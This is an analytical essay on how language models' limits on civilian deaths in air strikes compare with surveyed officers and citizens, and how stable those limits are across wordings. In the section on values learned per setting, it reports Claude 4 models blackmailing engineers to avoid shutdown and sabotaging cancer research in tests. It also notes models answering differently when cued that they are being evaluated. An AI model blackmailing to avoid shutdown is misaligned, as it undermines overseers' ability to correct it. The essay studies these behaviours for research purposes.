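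Statman told the Israel Democracy Institute that Israeli officers were "far less tolerant" of civilian deaths than their international counterparts, but the only foreign officers in the study were American. The officers also answered years before October 2023, when the Israeli military raised its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack. A survey of the same army today might give different numbers, so officers' views are a poor standard for a model unless one specifies which officers were asked and when.

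### What cadets are willing to trade

Soldiers of the same country also disagree along party lines. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed future American officers in 12 battalions of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at universities. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave more priority to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican did. Military training, including instruction in the law of war, only partly reduced this gap.

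The survey centres on what Bell calls the combatant's trilemma, in which a soldier can have any two of military advantage, the safety of the unit and the safety of civilians, but not all three. The magazine Inkstick illustrates it with an enemy outpost beside a family's house. An air strike destroys the outpost without risking any soldiers, but endangers the family. Sending in troops protects the family but endangers the troops. Doing nothing keeps everyone safe but leaves the outpost standing.

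A question about the headquarters or the air base covers only part of this choice because it takes the attacker's own risk as given, while officers in the field also have to weigh the danger to their own troops. A comparison between officers and models should therefore state the risk to the attacking force. Otherwise, an officer's answer may be based on a dangerous mission and a model's on a safe one.

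### What citizens are willing to trade

The closest human study to a full measurement of the trade-off is a conjoint experiment on 3,000 American adults. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, described an American invasion of a fictional country, Esor, that harbours terrorists. Each respondent compared five pairs of possible attacks, chose one from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The attacks differed in four ways:

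- The target was military, such as a senior commander, or civilian, such as a member of the government.
- The contribution to victory was insignificant, moderate, significant or crucial.
- The expected civilian deaths were 0–2, 20–22, 200–220 or 2,000–2,200.
- The civilians at risk did nothing for Esor's war, made a minor contribution or made a vital one.

Unlike the studies of language models, this survey varies expected deaths and military advantage independently for the same kind of attack. Although the questions never mentioned the law, respondents preferred to avoid civilian deaths and were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an attack on a military target than one on a civilian member of the government. Military effectiveness also affected their choices but did not override everything else. In separate comparisons of whole strategies for the war, only the wish to avoid American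 military deaths outweighed the legal and moral considerations.

Dill and Schubiger expected people who followed the proportionality rule to mind civilian deaths less when an attack contributed more to victory. They report finding three legal principles in people's answers: distinction, minimising civilian harm, and keeping the conduct of a war separate from its cause. Proportionality is not among them. People may still accept more deaths for a greater advantage, as with the Iranian nuclear site.

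The experiment also varied the reason for the war. An imminent terrorist attack on the United States raised support for the invasion by about 15 points on a 100-point scale, but it did not change people's judgments of individual attacks in the way a leading moral theory of war predicts. GPT-5 behaved somewhat similarly in Chupilkin's experiments, where a good reason for war changed its score far more than its trade-off.

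Americans will also give up some chance of success to reduce the number of deaths. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 adults to compare strikes on a Chinese or Russian weapons factory during a war with Japan. Each strike used one of six kinds of weapon, from cyber to nuclear, had a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success, and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. The number killed influenced the answers most.

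In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, the same researchers reported that preference for a low-fatality strike with a 65 per cent chance of success was 23 percentage points higher than for a high-fatality strike with a 95 per cent chance. Choosing the low-fatality strike means giving up nearly a third of the expected advantage. The number of lives saved in exchange can't be calculated, because the prompt described the deaths in words. Allison and colleagues did this deliberately, partly because precise figures can numb people and partly because the public rarely learns an exact estimate in advance. The prompt also said that the strike would kill "people", not civilians, and some respondents may have wondered whether workers in a weapons factory deserve the same protection as families living nearby.

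The public can seem far less protective of civilians when its own soldiers are at risk. Allison and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Sagan and Valentino in which most Americans would have backed a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. That is a hundred civilians per soldier, and some respondents might have accepted even more.

How a question describes the victim also affects people's answers. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch asked 2,204 people across five experiments about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by killing a bystander. Few people approved of the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. Under Additional Protocol I, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, so the law would treat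 the two cases alike.

### Comparing people with models

Without the sentence about testing, the chance of success affected the choices of the 20 models in Chupilkin's experiment more than civilian casualties did, while deaths mattered most to the Americans surveyed by Allison and colleagues. This does not show that models give civilian harm less weight than people do, because Chupilkin's "low" and "high" chances of success could be much further apart than the survey's 65 and 95 per cent, and his models were deciding whether to start a war.

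The officers' median of 50 is also hard to compare with the average of 37 expected deaths per strike for Llama 3.1 late in Drinkall's simulated air war, because the officers gave the most deaths they would accept, while the 37 is an average over strikes the model chose. Drinkall also recorded the most harmful strike in each simulation, and Llama 3.1 again scored highest. This measure shows only the worst option a model happened to choose, which could be a strike on a hospital, although it sounds more like a limit than the average does.

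No published study appears to have given a language model the scenarios about the headquarters and the air base. The nearest direct comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which put human experts and models through the same two-move wargame. The experts and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. How aggressive the models were also depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or only stated the team's actions. These models are now old, and a wargame covers many decisions besides proportionality, but the result shows how much the procedure can affect a comparison.

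#### The same text and conditions

A researcher could start with the printed scenarios and assign each run of the model to one of the six versions, as Statman and colleagues did with people. The model should see both targets in one conversation, because the human participants saw both and because order effects can't be tested otherwise. Since the usual practice is to start a new conversation for each question, a second batch of runs should present each target alone.

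The researcher should also give the model the same four answer options, including that it can't give a reasoned answer. The researcher should first calculate the median without the answers that Statman and colleagues excluded, then calculate a second median that counts "no deaths" as zero and "almost any number" as higher than every stated limit. This works because a median depends only on the ranking. For a cautious model that mostly answers "no deaths", the two medians would be very different.

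In Chupilkin's experiment, a single sentence mentioning a test of alignment changed the answers of all 20 models. Chupilkin recommends running an evaluation both with and without an obvious sign that the model is being evaluated. Neither version exactly matches the situation of people who fill in a survey, who know that researchers are studying them, so reporting both results is more informative than picking one.

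The published medians may also be in a model's training data, so an answer of 50 for the air base could come from the paper rather than from an assessment of the case. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people buy instant noodles, avoided this problem by using Korean survey data from 2010 that had never been public. For air strikes, researchers could similarly write new scenarios and put them to new officers before publishing anything.

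#### Disagreement between people and variation within a model

The officers' range of 30 to 200 deaths reflects differences among 99 people who each answered once, whereas a hundred answers from one model show how much a single respondent varies. If the middle half of the model's answers ran from 40 to 60, that would not show that the model is more reliable than the officers, because any one officer, if asked repeatedly, might also stay between 40 and 60.

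With repeated answers from the same officers, one could split the spread into two parts:

total variance = variance between officers + variance within an officer

Limits like these are best compared as ratios, so the calculation uses their logarithms. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true here, the officers' middle half would imply a standard deviation of ln(200/30)/1.35, or about 1.4. If one officer's answers on different days had a standard deviation of 0.5, an invented figure, the spread between officers would be √(1.4² − 0.5²), or about 1.3, so most of the total would be real disagreement. The model's range of 40 to 60 gives ln(60/40)/1.35, or about 0.3, which should be compared with the single officer's 0.5. Statman and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the real variation in one officer's answers is unknown.

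One person's answers to the same question probably vary over time. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reviews a long-standing theory that people answer survey questions by averaging whatever considerations come to mind at that moment, so their answers change from day to day. The same paper cites tests in which GPT-3.5 gave almost identical replies every time to several nuanced questions, as if each had a correct answer. A very narrow range of answers from a model may therefore reflect how its developer trained it more than how carefully it weighs lives.

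*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) separates disagreement among experts from variation in a model's repeated answers, using a survey about security. The six human experts disagreed widely. When a model repeatedly played the same expert, its answers overlapped only partly and rarely resembled those of the real experts.

Asking a model to play 234 different officers would not solve the problem either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared human survey answers with models' predictions of them. In one large dataset, the predictions typically had about half the spread of the human answers, and for 28 outcomes the model gave the same answer every time. Moon and colleagues found that models matched the general pattern of people's noodle purchases but not the spread of quantities, and that a model could match the human average well and still get the distribution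 badly wrong. A simulated group of officers could have a median of exactly 50 without any of the disagreement that makes the real result important.

It is simpler to treat each model as one respondent and take the median of its answers as its limit. The spread between the limits of, say, twenty models can then be compared with the spread between officers. Agreement among models would still mean less than agreement among officers who reached their views separately, because the models learned from much of the same text.

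#### What would count as a good result

Officers' answers vary so widely that checking whether a model's limit on civilian deaths falls within their middle half is a very weak test. A model that accepted 30 deaths in one wording and 200 in another would pass both times, even though its limit had risen nearly sevenfold. Such disagreement also weakens any benchmark that scores models against a few experts, as *WARBENCH* did, because another panel might have judged close cases differently.

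Sensitivity and resistance to bias are better grounds for comparison, because they concern changes in an answer and don't require a correct number. For each model, the researcher would measure how much the limit rises from the air base to the headquarters, and how much it shifts with the anchor, the tense and the order. Significance tests would make this comparison unfair to the models. With 10,000 runs, a hazard ratio of 1.4 for the anchor would be statistically significant, so the model would fail a test that the officers passed, even though 1.4 is well inside the officers' interval of 0.52 to 1.79. The researcher should instead compare effect sizes and their intervals. Narrowing the officers' interval would take several times as many officers.

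The researcher could then give models and officers the pairs of attacks from Dill and Schubiger's experiment. These state the deaths as numbers and vary the contribution to victory separately, so the answers would show how many more deaths each respondent accepts for each step up in military value. The task would be closer to the proportionality rule if the researcher removed the civilian targets and asked whether each attack's expected harm is excessive, as well as which attack is preferable. As a further check, Kremnitzer suggests imagining the enemy making the same attack on one's own civilians for a similar advantage. Officers may find it harder than models do to answer that question honestly.

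Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended partly on how it balanced harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. An American officer with a limit of 175 deaths and an Israeli officer with a limit below 50 could reasonably trust different models if they judge them by that balance.

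## What inconsistency says about a model's values

Most people would expect someone who values civilian lives to value them however the question is phrased. Suppose a model accepts up to 20 expected deaths in one wording and up to 40 in another, as in the invented example of the command post. The model may have no view about civilian deaths and merely respond to the prompt. It may have a view that the questions measure badly, or separate views for separate settings. It may also be a mistake to look for a single limit at all. Better measurement would help if the answers are noisy, and better training would help if the model has learned its values one setting at a time, but neither would produce a single limit if none exists.

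### No value behind the answers

A language model learns from text by people who disagree about war, and it can continue a text as a military lawyer, a general or a pacifist would. A sceptic would say that a new wording just makes the model imitate a different author. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe the view that a model is a superposition of billions of possible characters with no stable identity. If so, a threshold of 20 deaths is evidence about a prompt and the texts that resemble it, but very weak evidence about the model.

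The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted don't refute this. As Ajayi and colleagues point out, philosophers have long objected that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. A value should also predict choices in new cases, not just fit the ones already observed.

The sceptic can also cite *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026), in which three small open models reasoned within one ethical theory at a time, such as utilitarianism. The researchers asked three versions of the question for each scenario, turned the answers into logical statements and looked for contradictions. In the worst case, 78 per cent of answer pairs were contradictory. They conclude that a model must be internally coherent before anyone can align it with human values. But each scenario gives only three pairs, so 78 per cent could mean as few as seven pairs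 out of nine. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, which might justify different answers.

Ajayi and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers an outcome to another should also prefer a better version of it to that same alternative. Across 16 model configurations, the models chose an outcome at least as often with each improvement in only 59.5 per cent of cases. In the rest, they chose some worse version more often than a better one, even though they picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly.

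These results are also evidence that the models were not reacting only to superficial features of the prompt, because the quality of an outcome helped a great deal in predicting their choices. Given one choice for an outcome and one against it, a formula that used the version's rank distinguished them correctly about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after the researchers shuffled the ranks. In the command post example, approval falls steadily as deaths rise in both wordings, so the model's answers depend partly on the number of deaths, the most important fact in the prompt, as well as on the wording.

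A sceptic can reply that the pattern may be a regularity in human writing that models inherit, which is how Ajayi and colleagues prefer to describe it. One of the 16 configurations, GLM-4.5 Base, was trained only to predict text, with no training in how to behave, and the quality of an outcome helped to predict its choices too. The sceptic seems right about the pattern's origin, but people also get most of their values from others. For a decision about a strike, it matters more whether a tendency holds in the next case than where it came from.

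### One value, measured with noise

Perhaps the model has a limit of about 28 deaths, and one wording lowers its answers to 20 while the other raises them to 40. All measurements have errors, and averaging often reduces them, as it did with the bias toward option A in *Utility Engineering*.

The test that Ajayi and colleagues used may also overstate the inconsistency, because it counts a single small dip as a failure. Their example of a coherent response is a series of seven rates that climbs from 10 to 90 per cent. Each rate comes from 20 answers. If those answers were independent draws, a model whose true rates matched the example would fail the test about 60 per cent of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models to choose the most probable word, so chance probably explains only a minority of the failures.

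The test can also overstate coherence, because a model passes it if its rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of cases with a statistically clear upward trend, 58 per cent. Some of its apparent coherence may come from not responding to how good the outcome was.

Noise could still explain the inconsistency, although Ajayi and colleagues argue that it can't because it would spread evenly across topics. Without reasoning, the models passed the test in 68 per cent of cases about life and species but only 38 per cent of those about personal freedom. The figure for personal freedom is based on only three outcomes, however, and the similarly low figure for religion on one. Noise also doesn't spread evenly, because it affects answers most when two options are close in value, and such pairs may have been more common in the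 topics with low pass rates.

A better objection is that repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of its wording. To find a limit of 28, the researcher has to average over many wordings, and if thresholds typically differ as much as 20 and 40 do, it would take roughly a hundred wordings to estimate the average to within 10 per cent. Even then, a hundred prompts written by an air force might give a different average from a hundred written by a humanitarian organisation, and there is no neutral collection of prompts to settle which is right. The average is also of little benefit to an officer who asks a question in only one wording.

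### Values learned one setting at a time

Developers train models on examples from particular settings, so a model could learn one way to weigh civilian harm when it answers a law student and another when it plans a military campaign, and be consistent within each setting.

The best evidence for this comes from tests of blackmail rather than bombing decisions. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. That training was nearly all ordinary chats, while in the tests the models acted on their own and used software tools. In another test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not called Claude.

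Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways of retraining that model:

- About 10,000 examples very similar to the tests, in which the assistant resisted the temptation, cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent.
- Similar examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent.
- A far smaller set of chats, in which the assistant advised a *user* who faced a dilemma, worked as well as that larger set. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

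A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on examples resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In very different situations, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on the reasons for the right actions seems to have carried over to new settings better than training on the actions themselves, so a model's values need not be limited to situations like those in its training.

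Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting benefit from training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same in realistic tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two studies used different methods and models, so their findings don't strictly conflict. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In its experiments, trained behaviour spread more widely when a model's role in training was close to its default character. If an armed force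 trained a model in a role very unlike the usual helpful assistant, what the model learned might not carry over to other roles.

A model's values may also vary with language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that different moral values predict a model's judgements in different languages.

None of these experiments involved a trade-off like the one in the proportionality rule. "Never blackmail anyone" is a prohibition, and a prohibition probably carries over to a new setting more easily than a weight such as eight deaths per 100 rockets. A model could refuse to target civilians in every role and still have a different threshold for incidental civilian deaths in each one.

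A model's moral values can also affect its judgements of unrelated things. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences whose moral goodness was unrelated to their grammar, and others whose moral goodness was unrelated to the price of an object they mentioned. People judged grammar separately from morality. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, and gave 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. The commercial models didn't confuse morality with grammar, but some confused it with price. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, tended to rate an object as worth less when the sentence described wrongdoing. When Cho and colleagues reversed the signal for morality inside the open models, the models rated grammar and price more accurately.

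When applying the proportionality rule, this kind of confusion could lead a model to count civilian harm twice. Suppose a model accepts 0.08 deaths per rocket, and a vivid description of the families upstairs makes it rate 100 rockets as if they were 50. Its threshold drops from eight deaths to four, although its exchange rate hasn't changed. Researchers could check for this by asking the model to rate only the military advantage, with and without the description. If the rating changes, the model is misjudging the military advantage, which needs a different fix from an unstable trade-off.

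### No common measure

The interpretations so far depend on a good judge having a single limit, an assumption some philosophers would reject. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The sign of incommensurability is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice.

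Suppose a conscientious officer can't decide whether 15 deaths would be excessive for destroying the rocket store. If the harm and the advantage were exactly balanced, reducing the toll to 14 should make the strike acceptable. But the officer may be just as undecided at 14, yet quite sure that 14 deaths are better than 15. On this view, the officer's reasons don't require either answer across a range of death tolls, perhaps from 8 to 40.

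Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but holds that they can still be compared, and calls them "on a par". Her argument fits death tolls well. One death is clearly acceptable for destroying a large rocket store and 10,000 are clearly excessive, so the deaths and the military gain can be compared in both cases. It would be odd if a single additional death somewhere in between made them impossible to compare. Her view also fits the law, since people agree on how it applies only in extreme cases.

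A simpler explanation for the officer's hesitation is that a precise limit exists but the officer doesn't know where it is. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from yes/no answers, so it would help to add a third option, "the reasons don't settle it". A model with a real range of this kind should choose that option at both 14 and 15 deaths, and the edges of the range should stay the same when the wording changes. Most studies of models don't allow such an answer, so they can't distinguish parity from an unstable limit.

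In Statman and colleagues' Hebrew report, Kremnitzer proposes translating military advantage into lives saved on both sides wherever possible, because it is easier to weigh lives against lives. If models' answers were unstable mainly because civilian harm and military advantage lack a common measure, they should be much more stable when both options are measured in lives. But the self-driving-car dilemmas and the choices between American and Japanese patients both had lives on each side, and models' answers still changed with order or wording. So the lack of a common measure does not seem to explain why models keep changing their limits, though it may explain why nobody can name the correct one.

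### Careful process and good character

Some lawyers doubt that the proportionality rule was meant to set a number. Amichai Cohen, an Israeli law professor, describes the view that the drafters left "excessive" vague deliberately and that the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders take care. A commander has to gather the information a reasonable commander would, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians unless that would undermine the operation, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. No court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone. Cohen notes that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of breaking the rule, the attacker had also failed to take precautions.

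A model could do well by this standard without a stable threshold, but it would have to raise smaller bombs, better times to strike and missing intelligence every time, however the officer phrased the request. Li and colleagues found that models complied with the law more often when they wrote out a legal check first, which makes this plausible.

But careful work doesn't always remove the hard choice. In the rocket store case, no other weapon or hour would kill fewer than six residents. Kremnitzer also wants commanders to do much more before they weigh anything, but accepts that they have to weigh the advantage against the lives when no alternative is left. A model that advises on such a case will lean one way or the other, so we still have to ask what makes it lean that way.

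*In Bello Proportionality*, by de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, argues that disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance. It suggests looking at the rule through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character behind it. The question is then roughly what a humane and conscientious commander would do. Two such commanders might set different limits without either being at fault. This would excuse a model for having an unusual limit, but hardly for having one that changes with the wording of the question. As Nokhiz and colleagues observe, integrity of character presupposes that a person's commitments don't vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations.

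In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey warns that AI tools may reduce the proportionality judgement to a calculation and crowd out the legal and ethical reasoning that the law requires of a commander. She treats the NCV as an early example of this habit, which *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (2026) traces back to the Vietnam War. Her worry also applies to studies of thresholds, because planners could easily treat a published finding that some model's limit is 30 as a target or an anchor.

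Still, measuring a model's limit is different from telling a commander to obey it. If no one measures the limit implied by a model's recommendations, it remains in place and the commander can't see it. Dorsey's objection is strongest against having a model make these recommendations at all.

### Who sets the limit

Philosophers often defend coherence with the *money pump*, an argument that goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If they start with C, they would pay a dollar to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They end up with C again and three dollars poorer, and a trader can repeat the offers until their money runs out. Someone whose preferences fit a single ordering can't be exploited this way.

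If a model's limit on civilian deaths depends on wording, two options are enough for a money pump, in which the model gives up resources only to end up where it started. Suppose a strike is expected to kill 30 civilians. When the wording produces a limit of 20, the model prefers no attack and might give up an hour of drone time to cancel the strike. When the wording produces a limit of 40, it prefers the attack and might give up another hour to reinstate it.

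The usual reply is that nobody meets such a trader, and that a sensible person would notice the trick after one round. A model that receives each request in a new conversation can't notice it, because it has no record of earlier requests. But the first point still holds, because planners need only one approval to bomb something and so have no reason to lead a model through a cycle of choices.

The approval curve from the earlier example, in which doubling the deaths divided the odds of approval by four, shows how much that matters. At 100 expected deaths, the model approves the strike in about 4 per cent of runs with the first wording and 14 per cent with the second. A planner who uses the second wording and asks five times has a 52 per cent chance of getting at least one yes, which in effect raises the limit from 20 deaths to about 100. Rewording doubles the limit and repeated asking accounts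 for the rest of the increase, so even a perfectly coherent model would offer little protection if planners could keep asking.

An armed force could get a steady limit by using the same wording every time and taking the majority verdict over many runs. However, the limit would be 20 or 40 depending on the wording of the official form. The person who wrote the form might never know that they had made that choice, whereas whoever set the NCV chose the number knowingly.

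Incommensurable options can lead to losses too. Suppose that not attacking is on a par both with a strike that kills 28 people and with an otherwise identical strike that kills 30. A chooser could reasonably give up the first strike for no attack, and later give up no attack for the second strike. Each step is permissible, but together they lead to two more deaths than the first strike would have caused, with no added benefit. The chooser can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, which again requires remembering earlier choices.

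The money pump shows that inconsistency gives other people a way to steer the outcome. For a targeting system, this is a more pressing concern than whether the system has values. An inconsistent chooser may still have them, just as someone who pays more for the same wine with a French label may still like wine. One could defend the model by saying that either verdict is fine when the reasons don't settle the question. If so, a coin toss would be fine too, but people with an interest in the strike couldn't steer a coin toss as they could the model.

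### Whether human disagreement is an excuse

Even if experts' limits differ by a factor of ten, it is fair to criticize a model whose limit doubles when the facts haven't changed. The experts' disagreement excuses a model only for not having the correct limit, since nobody can say what that is. It wouldn't excuse an officer who approved a strike in the morning and rejected it on the same facts in the afternoon.

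Inconsistency also matters more when one model makes many decisions. Suppose an armed force considers 200 strikes, each with 30 expected civilian deaths, and divides the decisions among a hundred officers. If half the officers have limits above 30, they will approve about 100 of the strikes. Rewording the form might sway some officers, but those whose limits are far from 30 would give the same answer. If one model with a sharp limit decides all 200 strikes instead, it will approve none under the wording that gives it a limit of 20 and all of them, with 6,000 expected civilian deaths, under the wording that gives it a limit of 40.

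Disagreement also helps an institution catch mistakes. A military lawyer who sees the case differently can object, while a second copy of the same model will probably repeat the first one's error. But a model's owners can test it in ways that nobody can test an officer. Before using it, they can ask it about the same strike 10,000 times, find the wordings that change its answers, and retrain it or restrict how people may ask. The argument from human disagreement would be stronger if armed forces were known to run such tests.

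Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, replying to the comments in the Hebrew report, suggest a more modest standard for people that could also serve for models. Experts can reliably recognise blatantly excessive harm. Under this standard, states might refrain from attacking in doubtful cases unless the war threatens their existence, in which case they should follow the rule as best they understand it. A model could likewise sort strikes into clearly excessive, clearly acceptable and doubtful, and leave the doubtful ones to a commander. It would then have to apply two thresholds consistently instead of one, but neither would have to be exact.

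### Telling the readings apart

The readings make different predictions, which researchers could test.

| Reading | Repetition and rewording | Reasoning before answering | Other moral domains | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | Irrelevant changes move the limit as easily as relevant ones | The model argues for whatever the prompt suggests | Answers in one domain don't predict those in another | Strikes follow no steady limit |
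| One value, with noise | Shifts cancel out over many wordings | Less scatter around the same limit | Similar weight on civilian lives everywhere | Same limit as in the questionnaire |
| Separate values for each setting | Steady within a setting, with jumps between settings | Smaller jumps if the settings share principles | Values carry over only where training gave general reasons | A steady limit, but a different one |
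| No common measure | Mixed answers within a fixed range, steady ones outside it | More answers that the reasons don't settle it | Steady where both sides have the same unit | Either choice within the range |

Repeating the identical prompt does little to distinguish between the readings of inconsistency, because all of them allow for some sampling variation. Comparing results with and without reasoning is more informative. Reasoning raised the share of cases without a dip from 54 to 74 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and by similar or larger amounts for the two other GPT-5.4 models, but only from 76 to 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For GLM-4.5, it lowered the share from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues also found that with reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved a great deal on life and species but hardly at all on religion, where it had been least coherent. They suggest that reasoning brings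 out an ordering the model already has and can't supply a missing one. If the noise were the same everywhere, one would expect reasoning to help most where models did worst. *Utility Engineering*'s first author has also remarked that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1. This counts against pure noise too, because it describes a change in the rate itself and not just in the scatter around it.

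A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its actions is harder to interpret. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives reasons to expect such a gap, since good behaviour learned in short exchanges may not persist when a model gets tools and software for taking actions. The gap would be evidence against the model having a single value that is measured with noise, but it would be consistent with the model having either no values or separate values for each setting. To distinguish between those two possibilities, researchers would have to look at the actions alone. If the model stops at about the same death toll across simulated campaigns, with the deaths and military advantage stated each time, it has a steady limit for that setting.

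Training experiments could go further, because they change a value instead of only observing it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a suitable method, which involves training models on one value at a time and then measuring how much their adherence to many other values shifts. One could train a model to give more weight to bystanders in flood rescues, explaining the reasons in half of the runs, and then measure its threshold for the rocket store. If the threshold dropped only in the runs with reasons, that would suggest that the model had learned its values separately for each setting and that better training could connect them. If it dropped equally in all the runs, a single value would be the better explanation. If the threshold still varied as much with wording as before, a planner could still set the limit by rewording the prompt, whatever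 the training had done to the average.
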